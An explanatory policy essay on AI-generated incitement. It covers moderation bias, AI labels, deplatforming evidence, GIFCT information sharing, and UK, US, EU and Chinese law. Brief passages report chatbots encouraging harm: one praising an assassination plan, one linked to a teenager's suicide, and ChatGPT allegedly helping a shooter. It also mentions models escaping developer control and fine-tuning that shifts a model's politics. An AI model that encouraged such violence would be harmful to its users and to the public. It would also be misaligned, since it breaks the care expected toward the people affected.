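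Two moderators can be equally accurate even if one is less fair. In the invented fishing country, suppose 1,000 posts include 50 attacks on mainlanders and 50 on islanders. One moderator misses ten attacks on each group. Another catches every attack on mainlanders but misses 20 on islanders. If neither flags a harmless post, both make 20 mistakes and are 98% accurate, but the second protects islanders less than mainlanders.

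Platforms are unlikely to tell a moderating model to act as a partisan, but instructions written by one political side, or fine-tuning on its text, might have a similar effect. Civelli and colleagues tested only characters assigned through prompts. A platform can check for this bias by swapping group names in otherwise identical posts and comparing the decisions. It should also report missed attacks and wrongful flags separately for each group. Larger models divided more sharply along political lines in this study, so choosing a larger model does not guarantee fairer moderation.

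### Labels on AI-generated text

A platform can label AI-written text instead of removing it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested whether a label makes such text less persuasive. Each participant read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. Some saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect, how accurate participants thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

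*Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the study, published in a journal in 2026, had 1,601 American participants. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, so disbelief in the labels doesn't explain the result. Older participants did react more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

Earlier research on labelling AI-written text gave mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people found arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. In another, the label made little difference when the message suited the reader's personality.

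The wording of the label may explain part of the disagreement. Gallegos and colleagues called the model an expert trained in US policy, which could have reassured readers. A label saying "An automated account posted this, and its operator is unknown" might have had a different effect. They also chose less polarising issues and collected the data in 2024, when people had less experience with AI. The result is good evidence that a platform shouldn't rely on authorship labels to protect readers from persuasion, but it does not show how a label would affect a call to violence.

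Labels that identify machine-written posts also make readers less likely to mistake 300 automated accounts for angry neighbours. To apply these labels, the platform has to know which posts are automated. GROVER missed most of the fine-tuned GPT-2 text, which is a reason not to rely on detection software alone. Evidence about the account, such as how often it posts, may be more useful.

### Limiting spread and removing accounts

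A platform can also leave a post up but stop recommending it or make it harder to share. This is a reasonable response to a doubtful post, because if the platform is wrong, the author loses some readers rather than the right to speak. However, an author who doesn't know about the restriction cannot contest it.

The evidence on removing accounts and communities is fairly encouraging, though most of it predates widespread use of chatbots. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) studied Reddit's closure of two hateful forums in 2015. More of the forums' users left Reddit than expected, and those who stayed reduced their use of hateful terms by at least 80%. The researchers counted words from a fixed list, so they could have missed people who switched to coded language.

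In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023), two researchers at Meta, examined six occasions when Facebook removed known members of banned hate organisations. They report that the organisations' wider audiences then saw and produced less hateful content on average. The people closest to the removed members reacted with some backlash at first, but their engagement later fell too. The study covers only Facebook, so some of them may have become more active elsewhere.

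In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) studied two communities, one of Donald Trump's supporters and one of incels, that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against their forums. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, but signs of toxicity and radicalisation increased among the users who had moved from the Trump forum. Removal may therefore reduce a movement's audience but leave a smaller, more extreme group. This trade-off is hard to judge for incitement because a few committed people can be enough for an attack.

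None of these studies involved accounts run by language models. An operator can replace such an account with a new character in minutes, whereas a human organiser takes years to gain experience and personal loyalty. The new character still starts without followers, so removal should do most damage to an automated campaign that has spent months building an audience, and least to one that replies to other people's popular posts, which already have an audience.

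### Sharing signals between companies

Suppose a developer closes the account of a user who generated 300 posts blaming islanders for a ferry accident that never happened. The developer doesn't know where the posts went, and the social media platform that received them sees only mild posts from 300 different accounts, with no indication that one person ordered them all. If the developer shared the false story's main details, the platform could search a small set of posts instead of millions.

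GIFCT is the main industry body for this kind of exchange about terrorism. Seven companies, including Anthropic, TikTok and GitHub, joined in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). By November 2026 it had 44 members. GIFCT's *Membership* also lists Google, Meta and Microsoft, but in September 2026 it did not list OpenAI, one of the largest chatbot developers, or Hugging Face, a leading model host. Both may share information in other ways.

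Members can also coordinate through GIFCT's Incident Response Framework when an attack has an online side, such as a live-streamed video. GIFCT activated it 14 times in 2025, and GIFCT (2026) reports a record number of activations in 2026. These figures don't measure whether the framework works. GIFCT revised the framework in 2025, so the increase could reflect more attacks, broader criteria or members who report incidents sooner.

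Hashes can't connect 300 differently worded posts, and GIFCT is looking for other signals. GIFCT's *Year Six Working Groups* describes a group of technical staff who are discussing how to analyse audio, share web addresses and map users' movements between services. The earlier working group on AI proposed a system that could trace coordinated campaigns across platforms and flag suspicious fine-tuning without revealing personal information. Protecting personal information would be hard, because a record of someone's movements across several services can identify them even without a name. Companies could start by exchanging web addresses and examples of false stories, which is less intrusive than exchanging lists of users.

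The Christchurch Call Foundation's 2026 report recommends permanent channels between AI developers and social media platforms. Writing for VOX-Pol, its researchers Czerwinsky and Macdonald add that these channels should be open to outside researchers and people who work in violence prevention, who often know the small websites that will never join an industry forum. They also want developers to test models separately for each kind of extremism, because a general category of "violent extremist content" hides differences in language and symbols, and to publish information about the tests. The case for separate tests fits the results on coded language, where the best model's scores differed between two forums. However, separate tests cost more, and the AI working group found that few small AI companies take part in such joint efforts.

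### Protecting lawful dissent

Critics of moderation fear that it will silence lawful dissent. The base-rate example supports them, since a detector with a 1% false positive rate flagged nearly 100,000 harmless posts. Many of the posts most likely to be flagged come from people with good reasons to write about violence, such as reporters, historians and victims. GIFCT's working group lists over-moderation, the misclassification of free speech, and poor coverage of some languages and regions among the weaknesses of current safeguards.

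Mistakes may also fall mainly on one group. Suppose mainlanders and islanders each write half of the 10 million posts, and the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the mainlanders' harmless posts and 1.5% of the islanders'. The overall rate is still 1%, but islanders lose about 75,000 lawful posts and mainlanders about 25,000. If the islanders are protesting against the government at the time, the effect is close to censorship, even if the platform did not intend it.

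An appeal lets someone whose post was removed ask for another decision, preferably from a person who has not seen the first one. GIFCT requires its members to be able to handle appeals. But if only one in 20 of the writers in the base-rate example appealed, the platform would learn of about 5,000 of its 99,990 mistakes. An appeal may also come too late to help, for example when the post is about a demonstration the next day. For doubtful cases that don't involve an immediate threat, a platform could wait for human review before removing anything.

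Shared databases complicate appeals. If one company wrongly adds a protest video's hash to GIFCT's database, several others may remove the video. When a user wins an appeal at one of those companies, the hash stays in the database until the company that submitted it withdraws it. Other members can register disagreement, but at the end of 2024 only about 2% of hashes had any feedback. Nearly all of that feedback was agreement, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because members gave no feedback on the rest.

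Transparency lets outsiders see patterns that no single appeal would reveal. GIFCT's members must publish regular reports with moderation data, and four companies published their first in 2024 while preparing to join. Readers can learn little from the total number of removals, because a rise could mean more extremism, better detection or more mistakes. Useful reports would give the number of appeals, the share that succeeded, and the error rates by language and political side. Participants at a meeting described in Wilton Park's *Artificial intelligence, online platforms and extremist content* (2026) worried that moderation standards were falling on major platforms and that governments and researchers could see too little of what the companies do.

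Outside auditors can check decisions that nobody has appealed. START, an American research centre on terrorism, helped review GIFCT's database and recommended ways to make it more accurate and transparent, according to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*. Auditing the hashes alone would achieve little, because it is extremely difficult to reconstruct a picture from its hash. Auditors need the original material from the companies that submitted the hashes, and some companies may already have deleted it under privacy rules.

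Auditors should also look for inciting posts that the platform missed, but a simple random sample is a poor way to find them. In the base-rate example, the detector missed 100 inciting posts among the nearly 9.9 million it did not flag, or about one in 99,000. An auditor who read 10,000 of those posts at random would have about a 10% chance of finding one. Auditors would find more by taking extra samples from posts that users had reported or that the detector had almost flagged. They would then weight the results so that these posts don't count for more than their true share.

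## Choosing a legal response

Companies take most of those precautions voluntarily and can often skip them. To compel action, a legislature can direct a law at the user who publishes an inciting text, the person who builds a model to produce such texts, the company that runs a chatbot, or the platform that carries the text to readers. Criminal law works best against people who knew what they were doing, so it suits the user much better than the company.

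### The user who publishes

A person who publishes an inciting post is liable for it whether or not a chatbot wrote the words. Jonathan Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation until November 2026, reasons in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025) that the user can read the text before publishing it, so the law applies as usual even if AI made the propaganda more polished or quicker to produce. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, treats AI-generated material that users share on a platform the same way as material that people made themselves.

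The main gap in the law is unpublished conversations with chatbots, which Hall calls a "closed loop". It is not an offence to encourage a chatbot to commit terrorism, and only the user sees its replies. British terrorism law therefore does not cover the conversation unless the user starts preparing an attack or obtains instructions for one. Quinn reports in *GenAI Could Be Weaponised by Extremists, Warns UK Watchdog* that Jaswant Singh Chail's chatbot called his plan to assassinate the Queen "very wise". Chail went to prison for what he did at Windsor Castle, but nobody was held responsible for the chatbot's reply.

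Another gap concerns chatbots that post to public forums by themselves. A prosecutor must show that the person behind the chatbot could predict what it would say, which Hall thinks will usually be impossible. This should become easier once the operator has seen the account call for violence repeatedly and could therefore expect it to do so again, but the first few posts may still go unpunished.

Parliament could narrow the first gap by extending the offence of encouraging terrorism to private communications. Hall warns that this would have far-reaching and not necessarily desirable consequences. People say things to a chatbot that they would never say in public, often to work out their own views, and the police could enforce such a law only by reading those conversations.

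### The person who builds a model to incite

Suppose a militant in the invented fishing country fine-tunes an open-weight model to urge attacks on ferries and puts it online, but posts no messages himself. Hall reviewed the British offences that might apply to someone who builds such a model and found that few do.

Section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* probably doesn't apply to a model's builder, because the builder doesn't publish what the model later writes. Section 2 covers services that give people access to terrorist publications, but only publications that already exist. Section 5 covers preparing acts of terrorism, which don't include encouraging terrorism.

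That leaves the Serious Crime Act 2007, which punishes people who encourage or assist someone else's crime. It could apply if the builder gave the model directly to a user and intended to help that user publish inciting text. The prosecutor would have to prove that the builder intended the narrow kind of propaganda that is criminal, not just propaganda in general. Believing that users would commit the offence is not enough, because Parliament excluded sections 1 and 2 from the part of the Act that covers such belief.

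| What the model is built to do | Can British terrorism law reach the builder? |
|---|---|
| Give instructions for attacks | Yes, if the builder intends to help terrorists, and sometimes without that intent |
| Write propaganda for users to publish | Rarely, and mainly if the builder deals directly with the user |
| Radicalise users in private conversations | Almost never |

Hall tested the case in the last row himself. Quinn reports that Hall made an "Osama bin Laden" chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users create characters for others to talk to. The chatbot soon disappeared from the site, but making it was legal.

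The remedy Hall considers is a "tool-type" offence, modelled on the law against making hacking software. A prosecutor would have to prove what the software was for, but not that anyone had used it. The difficulty lies in the wording. One version would punish anyone who makes a model intending it to generate statements that encourage terrorism. English law can treat a result as intended if the person knew it was virtually certain, and this would catch the makers of ordinary chatbots. If one conversation in a million produced such a statement, the chance that ten million conversations would produce none is

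(1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.005%.

A developer who knew these figures would be virtually certain that the chatbot would encourage terrorism at some point. The same version could also apply to a satirist.

Hall therefore prefers to limit the offence to software specifically designed for the purpose. But he expects it to be immensely difficult to prove that somebody designed a model to produce the narrow range of text that terrorism law forbids. His preferred solution is instead an offence of making software designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality, which he thinks would cover most terrorist propaganda without labelling the maker a terrorist. This offence would treat ideologies unevenly, because a model built to urge the murder of landlords, police officers or members of parliament might not stir up hatred on any of those grounds.

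The strongest argument against a new offence is that Hall knew of no chatbot designed for terrorist radicalisation. Terrorists also use vans, and nobody prosecutes the manufacturers for that. Much harmful text never leads to an attack, and harmless material occasionally does. The man who murdered a worshipper near Finsbury Park Mosque in 2017 was obsessed with a BBC documentary, and the BBC was rightly not liable. New offences could also deter software developers from working in Britain, and would seldom reach those abroad.

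Hall replies that Parliament took many years to respond to the harms of the internet, and that an offence would make clear to companies that they should not offer such chatbots, even if prosecutions were rare. The Home Secretary agreed to consider the recommendation as part of wider plans for AI legislation (Mahmood, *Response to the 2023 annual report*, 2025). *Round 2* (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, 2026) notes that the Crime and Policing Bill then before Parliament contained an offence of this type only for generators of child sexual abuse images.

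### American lawsuits against chatbot companies

A company that runs a chatbot rarely intends it to give any particular reply, so plaintiffs in the United States rely on civil claims such as negligence, which don't require that intent. Companies can raise two defences against these claims.

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, prevents online services from being liable as the publisher or speaker of information that another person provided, according to the Congressional Research Service. It is unclear whether a chatbot's reply counts as information from another person. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) sets out the main positions. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, says that it does not protect a company that helped create the content. Jess Miers, a law professor, agrees that developers are at least partly creators, but would not hold a company liable if a user deliberately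 defeated its reasonable safeguards. The law professor Eugene Volokh points out that treating the chatbot itself as the speaker would leave an injured person with nobody to sue.

Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham Law School told Fortune (2025) that immunity is more likely to survive when AI quotes or excerpts other people's material, as a search engine does. If courts adopt this view, the law will oddly favour retrieval over generation. A company might keep its immunity if its chatbot quoted a militant's call to burn nets, but might lose it if the chatbot summarised the same call.

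The other defence is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The leading ruling came in a lawsuit brought by the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI character. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed. The judge was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage, though Cheddar reports that she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that she also accepted that the app might be a product under product liability law and that the company owed a duty of care. She limited the product claims to defects in the app and excluded the ideas its characters expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

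Lawyers disagree about whether the judge should have gone further. FIRE argues that she failed to appreciate what her decision would mean for free speech. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) quotes Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, who replies that a chatbot's output comes from statistical correlation and communicates no person's thoughts. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, thinks the question of whether the output is speech is less decisive than it seems, because speech loses protection when it is incitement or a threat.

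Classifying a chatbot's output as speech could decide an incitement case. The plaintiff would probably have to satisfy the American incitement test, which requires intent, and a company that never wanted the reply would win. If the output isn't speech at all, the government would be free to restrict what chatbots say about politics. A plaintiff could avoid this question by suing over the product's design, for example by arguing that the chatbot kept agreeing with a user who described an attack, whatever the user's ideology.

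Courts have yet to decide whether that argument works in cases involving violence. In litigation over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow, who says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, replies that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI from her claims (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Florida is also suing OpenAI under consumer protection law, and a federal judge has returned that case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

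Defamation law already offers a narrower option. Google failed in July 2026 to end a conservative activist's suit over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A company could face a similar claim if its chatbot falsely accused a named islander of sinking a ferry, but not if the chatbot called for attacks on islanders in general.

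Volokh's main objection to civil liability is that juries would punish works for the reactions of a tiny part of their audience. He does not want a jury to decide, for example, whether it was reasonable for *Romeo and Juliet* to portray teenage suicide romantically. The objection is strong against claims about a chatbot's ideas, but weaker against a claim that the company ignored its own warnings about a particular user.

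### ChatGPT under EU law

Regulation can require a company to take precautions before anyone is hurt. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to assess each year how they might spread illegal content or endanger public security, elections and fundamental rights. They must also reduce those risks, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The Act relies on other EU law and national law to determine which content is illegal, including incitement.

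On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). It averages 159 million monthly users in the EU, and the threshold for designation is 45 million (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Its duties include removing illegal content (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026), and the maximum fine is 6% of global turnover (EMARKETER, *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*).

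After some hesitation, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine because it answers questions, including by searching the web. Agence Europe had reported earlier that ChatGPT was not strictly a search platform, and that the Commission had said large AI models could fall under the Digital Services Act if they were part of a service the Act already covered, as Grok is part of X. It is still unclear how the Act's duties apply to answers that ChatGPT composes without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission's supervision to settle many such questions over the coming months.

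The threshold depends on a service's size, which is a poor guide to how extreme its replies are. Gab's chatbot Arya did far worse than ChatGPT in ISD's tests, but it would need 45 million monthly users in the EU to face the same duties.

The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems however many users they have, but only a few of its rules concern persuasion. It bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, even if distortion was not the aim. A calm argument for violence might be neither manipulative nor deceptive. Developers of the most powerful models must assess "systemic risks", and the Act's voluntary code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of four such risks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content.

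Someone who fine-tunes an existing model escapes most of these duties. The Commission's guidance generally treats them as the developer of a new model only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Chen and colleagues shifted a model's politics with 100 examples, which takes a tiny fraction of that.

### Chatbots outside Britain's Online Safety Act

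The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including terrorism content. According to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), a chatbot falls under the Act only if it lets users share content with one another, searches the internet or publishes pornography. The Act imposes no duties for a chatbot that does none of these things, even though it can be just as dangerous to a lonely user.

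The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government a power to close this gap. The government's consultation on how to use that power runs from 8 December 2026 to 26 January 2027. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says that companies would have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content or face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The announcement gives child abuse images, intimate images and the encouragement of suicide as examples, but doesn't mention terrorism.

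Bringing more chatbots under the Act may do little about radicalisation. The Act takes its definition of terrorism content from terrorism law, and Hall concluded that a private conversation with a chatbot usually involves no terrorism offence, so there may be no illegal content to remove. The law firm Taylor Wessing also questions whether the output of a company's own chatbot triggers the safety duties. The new regulations would therefore need to define when a chatbot's output to a single user is illegal.

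While the power was still in draft, Hall objected that it let ministers amend "any" provision of the Act through regulations that Parliament could accept or reject but not change. He noted that ministers could in principle create new criminal offences this way. The argument for the power is speed, since a new Act of Parliament might come too late to govern the technology. A duty to publish independent evidence before each vote would meet part of Hall's objection and add little delay.

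### American frontier laws and Chinese training data

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate developers of the most powerful models, but hardly cover speech. The California law concerns catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars of damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. This list does not include persuading people to commit violence. The New York law, which takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois law cover similar catastrophes.

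None of these laws requires a developer to cover incitement in the safety framework it must publish, though a developer could choose to. Bloomberg Government reports that a separate 2025 California law requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content. That requirement could be a model for a law on threats of violence.

China regulates training data directly. Its 2023 rules for public AI services forbid content that promotes terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred, or that incites separatism or subversion of state power. Under a technical standard first issued in 2024, developers may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. They must also check at least 4,000 items from the training data by hand, and at least 96% of those must pass. Finally, they must use software to check a sample of at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that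 sample must pass.

Even if the checks were done honestly, a dataset of a billion documents could pass both even if 2% of them, or 20 million, were harmful. The definition of harm is a more serious problem, because its first category is content that violates "core socialist values". A regulator using this definition will remove calls for multiparty elections along with calls for bombings. The standard also limits how often a model may refuse questions that it ought to answer, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything. That limit is still worth copying, though its value depends on who chooses the questions.

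### The platform that spreads the output

Platforms face the shortest deadline. A 2021 EU regulation lets national authorities order services that host users' content to remove terrorist content within an hour. Services that persistently fail to comply can be fined up to 4% of their global turnover. The regulation exempts material published for education, journalism, art, research or countering terrorism.

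A removal order has to identify the content, normally by its web address. This works well for an attack video that the authorities have found, but badly for 300 differently worded posts from one language model, because officials would have to find them all, and the operator could generate another 300 in the meantime. Removal orders also cover only what a service stores for users and makes public, so they don't apply to a chatbot's private reply.

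Critics object that an hour is too short to judge whether a post glorifies terrorism or reports on it, and that the order need not come from a court. A platform with two employees may simply delete whatever an order mentions. Both the platform and the author can challenge an order in court under the regulation. The platform must keep the removed material for six months so that it can restore it, but, as with platforms' own appeals, the restoration may come too late.

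In the United States, by contrast, Section 230 usually protects a platform from civil claims over posts that users wrote. Facebook used this defence to avoid a terrorism-related suit in 2020, according to Fortune. A user who pastes in a chatbot's text is still the one who posted it, but the protection is much less certain when the platform's own chatbot writes the post. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) summarises an article by the lawyer Graham Ryan, who predicts that courts will not extend immunity to AI services that materially contribute to content. Ryan also warns that such rulings could reopen the question of platforms' liability for social media in general.

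### The civil-liberties case

Opponents of new laws first object that extremism is hard to define. Hall observes that proposals to ban groups for extremism tend to fail because nobody has found a satisfactory legal definition. Officials who act on loose criteria can punish people for very little. Turkey, for example, treated anyone who used an encrypted messaging app called ByLock as a member of a banned organisation. A rule against "extremist models" would carry the same danger, and a model is easier to target than a person because it has no legal representation and may have only a few thousand users.

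The best reply is to use definitions that courts have already tested. Hall considers the British definition of terrorism workable despite the criticism it attracts. A legislature that regulated only incitement and terrorism content would leave most extremist text lawful, including the earlier sentence about denying islanders the vote. People who think such text makes violence more likely will find this unsatisfactory, but a law that covered it would have to distinguish it from harsh partisan argument.

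Even a precise law could discourage companies from offering lawful partisan models. Suppose a company earns £1 million a year from unions, churches and party newspapers that want a model with their own outlook, and faces a possible fine of £18 million if one of those models incites violence. The company would expect to save money by dropping all these customers if it thought the chance of a fine was above about 6% a year. They would lose their models even though they had done nothing wrong and no official had told the company to drop them.

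Restricting what models may write also disadvantages users. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, stresses their right to receive information. Hall adds that AI helps people with poor literacy or learning difficulties to express themselves, especially to officials. Restrictions therefore fall partly on people who have few other ways to make their case.

Lawmakers can reduce the pressure on companies to make bland models by regulating their precautions instead of individual replies. A company that had tested its models, answered complaints and kept records wouldn't be fined for one bad reply. The tests should score support for violence separately from political leaning, and the law should not penalize leaning. This protects a fiercely conservative or socialist model as long as it doesn't justify violence, though companies that dislike uncertainty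 may still prefer bland ones.

Governments may also use such laws to steer models towards their own politics, as China does openly. In July 2025, US President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks these terms may have to pay to replace its model.

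Defenders of the order can argue that it covers only what the government buys, and that a government needs models its employees can trust whatever their politics. The order also lets developers comply partly through transparency, for example by disclosing a model's system prompt.

Critics answer that a large developer is unlikely to maintain a separate model for the government, so a condition on federal contracts can affect the models the public uses. The order also defines neutrality unevenly, since the only "ideological dogma" it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause associated with the left. A later president could keep the wording and replace the example with one from the right. Branum warns that if chatbot output had no constitutional protection, a government could go beyond setting conditions on what it buys and require chatbots to recognise only two genders or to reject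 interracial marriage.

A neutrality clause that relied on published tests with matched prompts would not address incitement, but both sides could accept it because anyone could check whether the government was asking for balance or for its own opinions.

### Which law fits which failure

Each law works best where the party it binds can foresee the harm and do something about it.

| Failure | Best-fitting response | Main weakness |
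|---|---|---|
| A user publishes an inciting text that a chatbot wrote | Existing incitement law, plus removal orders to the platform | The user may be anonymous or abroad |
| An automated account starts calling for violence | Platform duties at once, and prosecution if the operator lets it continue | The first posts may go unpunished |
| Someone builds a model specifically to incite | A tool-type offence that covers every ideology | Proving the model's purpose |
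| A mainstream chatbot encourages a user's violent plans in private | Duties to test and reduce risk, plus civil claims over design | Unclear what is illegal in a private reply |
| An update makes a deployed chatbot extreme | Duties to keep records, report incidents and allow audits | Small companies often fall below the thresholds |
| State propaganda tilts the training data or search results | Disclosure of data sources and independent testing | Disclosure doesn't remove the tilt |
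| A model has a lawful partisan slant | Disclosure at most | Some people will find the slant offensive |

The best choice also depends on the country. American legislatures have little power to restrict text that doesn't meet the constitutional test for incitement, so design, record-keeping and consumer protection are the most promising subjects for legislation there. European regulators already have stronger powers over illegal content, but they need to decide how those powers apply to a model's reply that only one person reads. Britain has to answer the same question before its new regulations can do much about radicalisation.

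None of the duties on companies would help against a model that someone has downloaded and runs at home. The law can still apply to the person who built the model for violence or who publishes its output, but the police have to find that person first.
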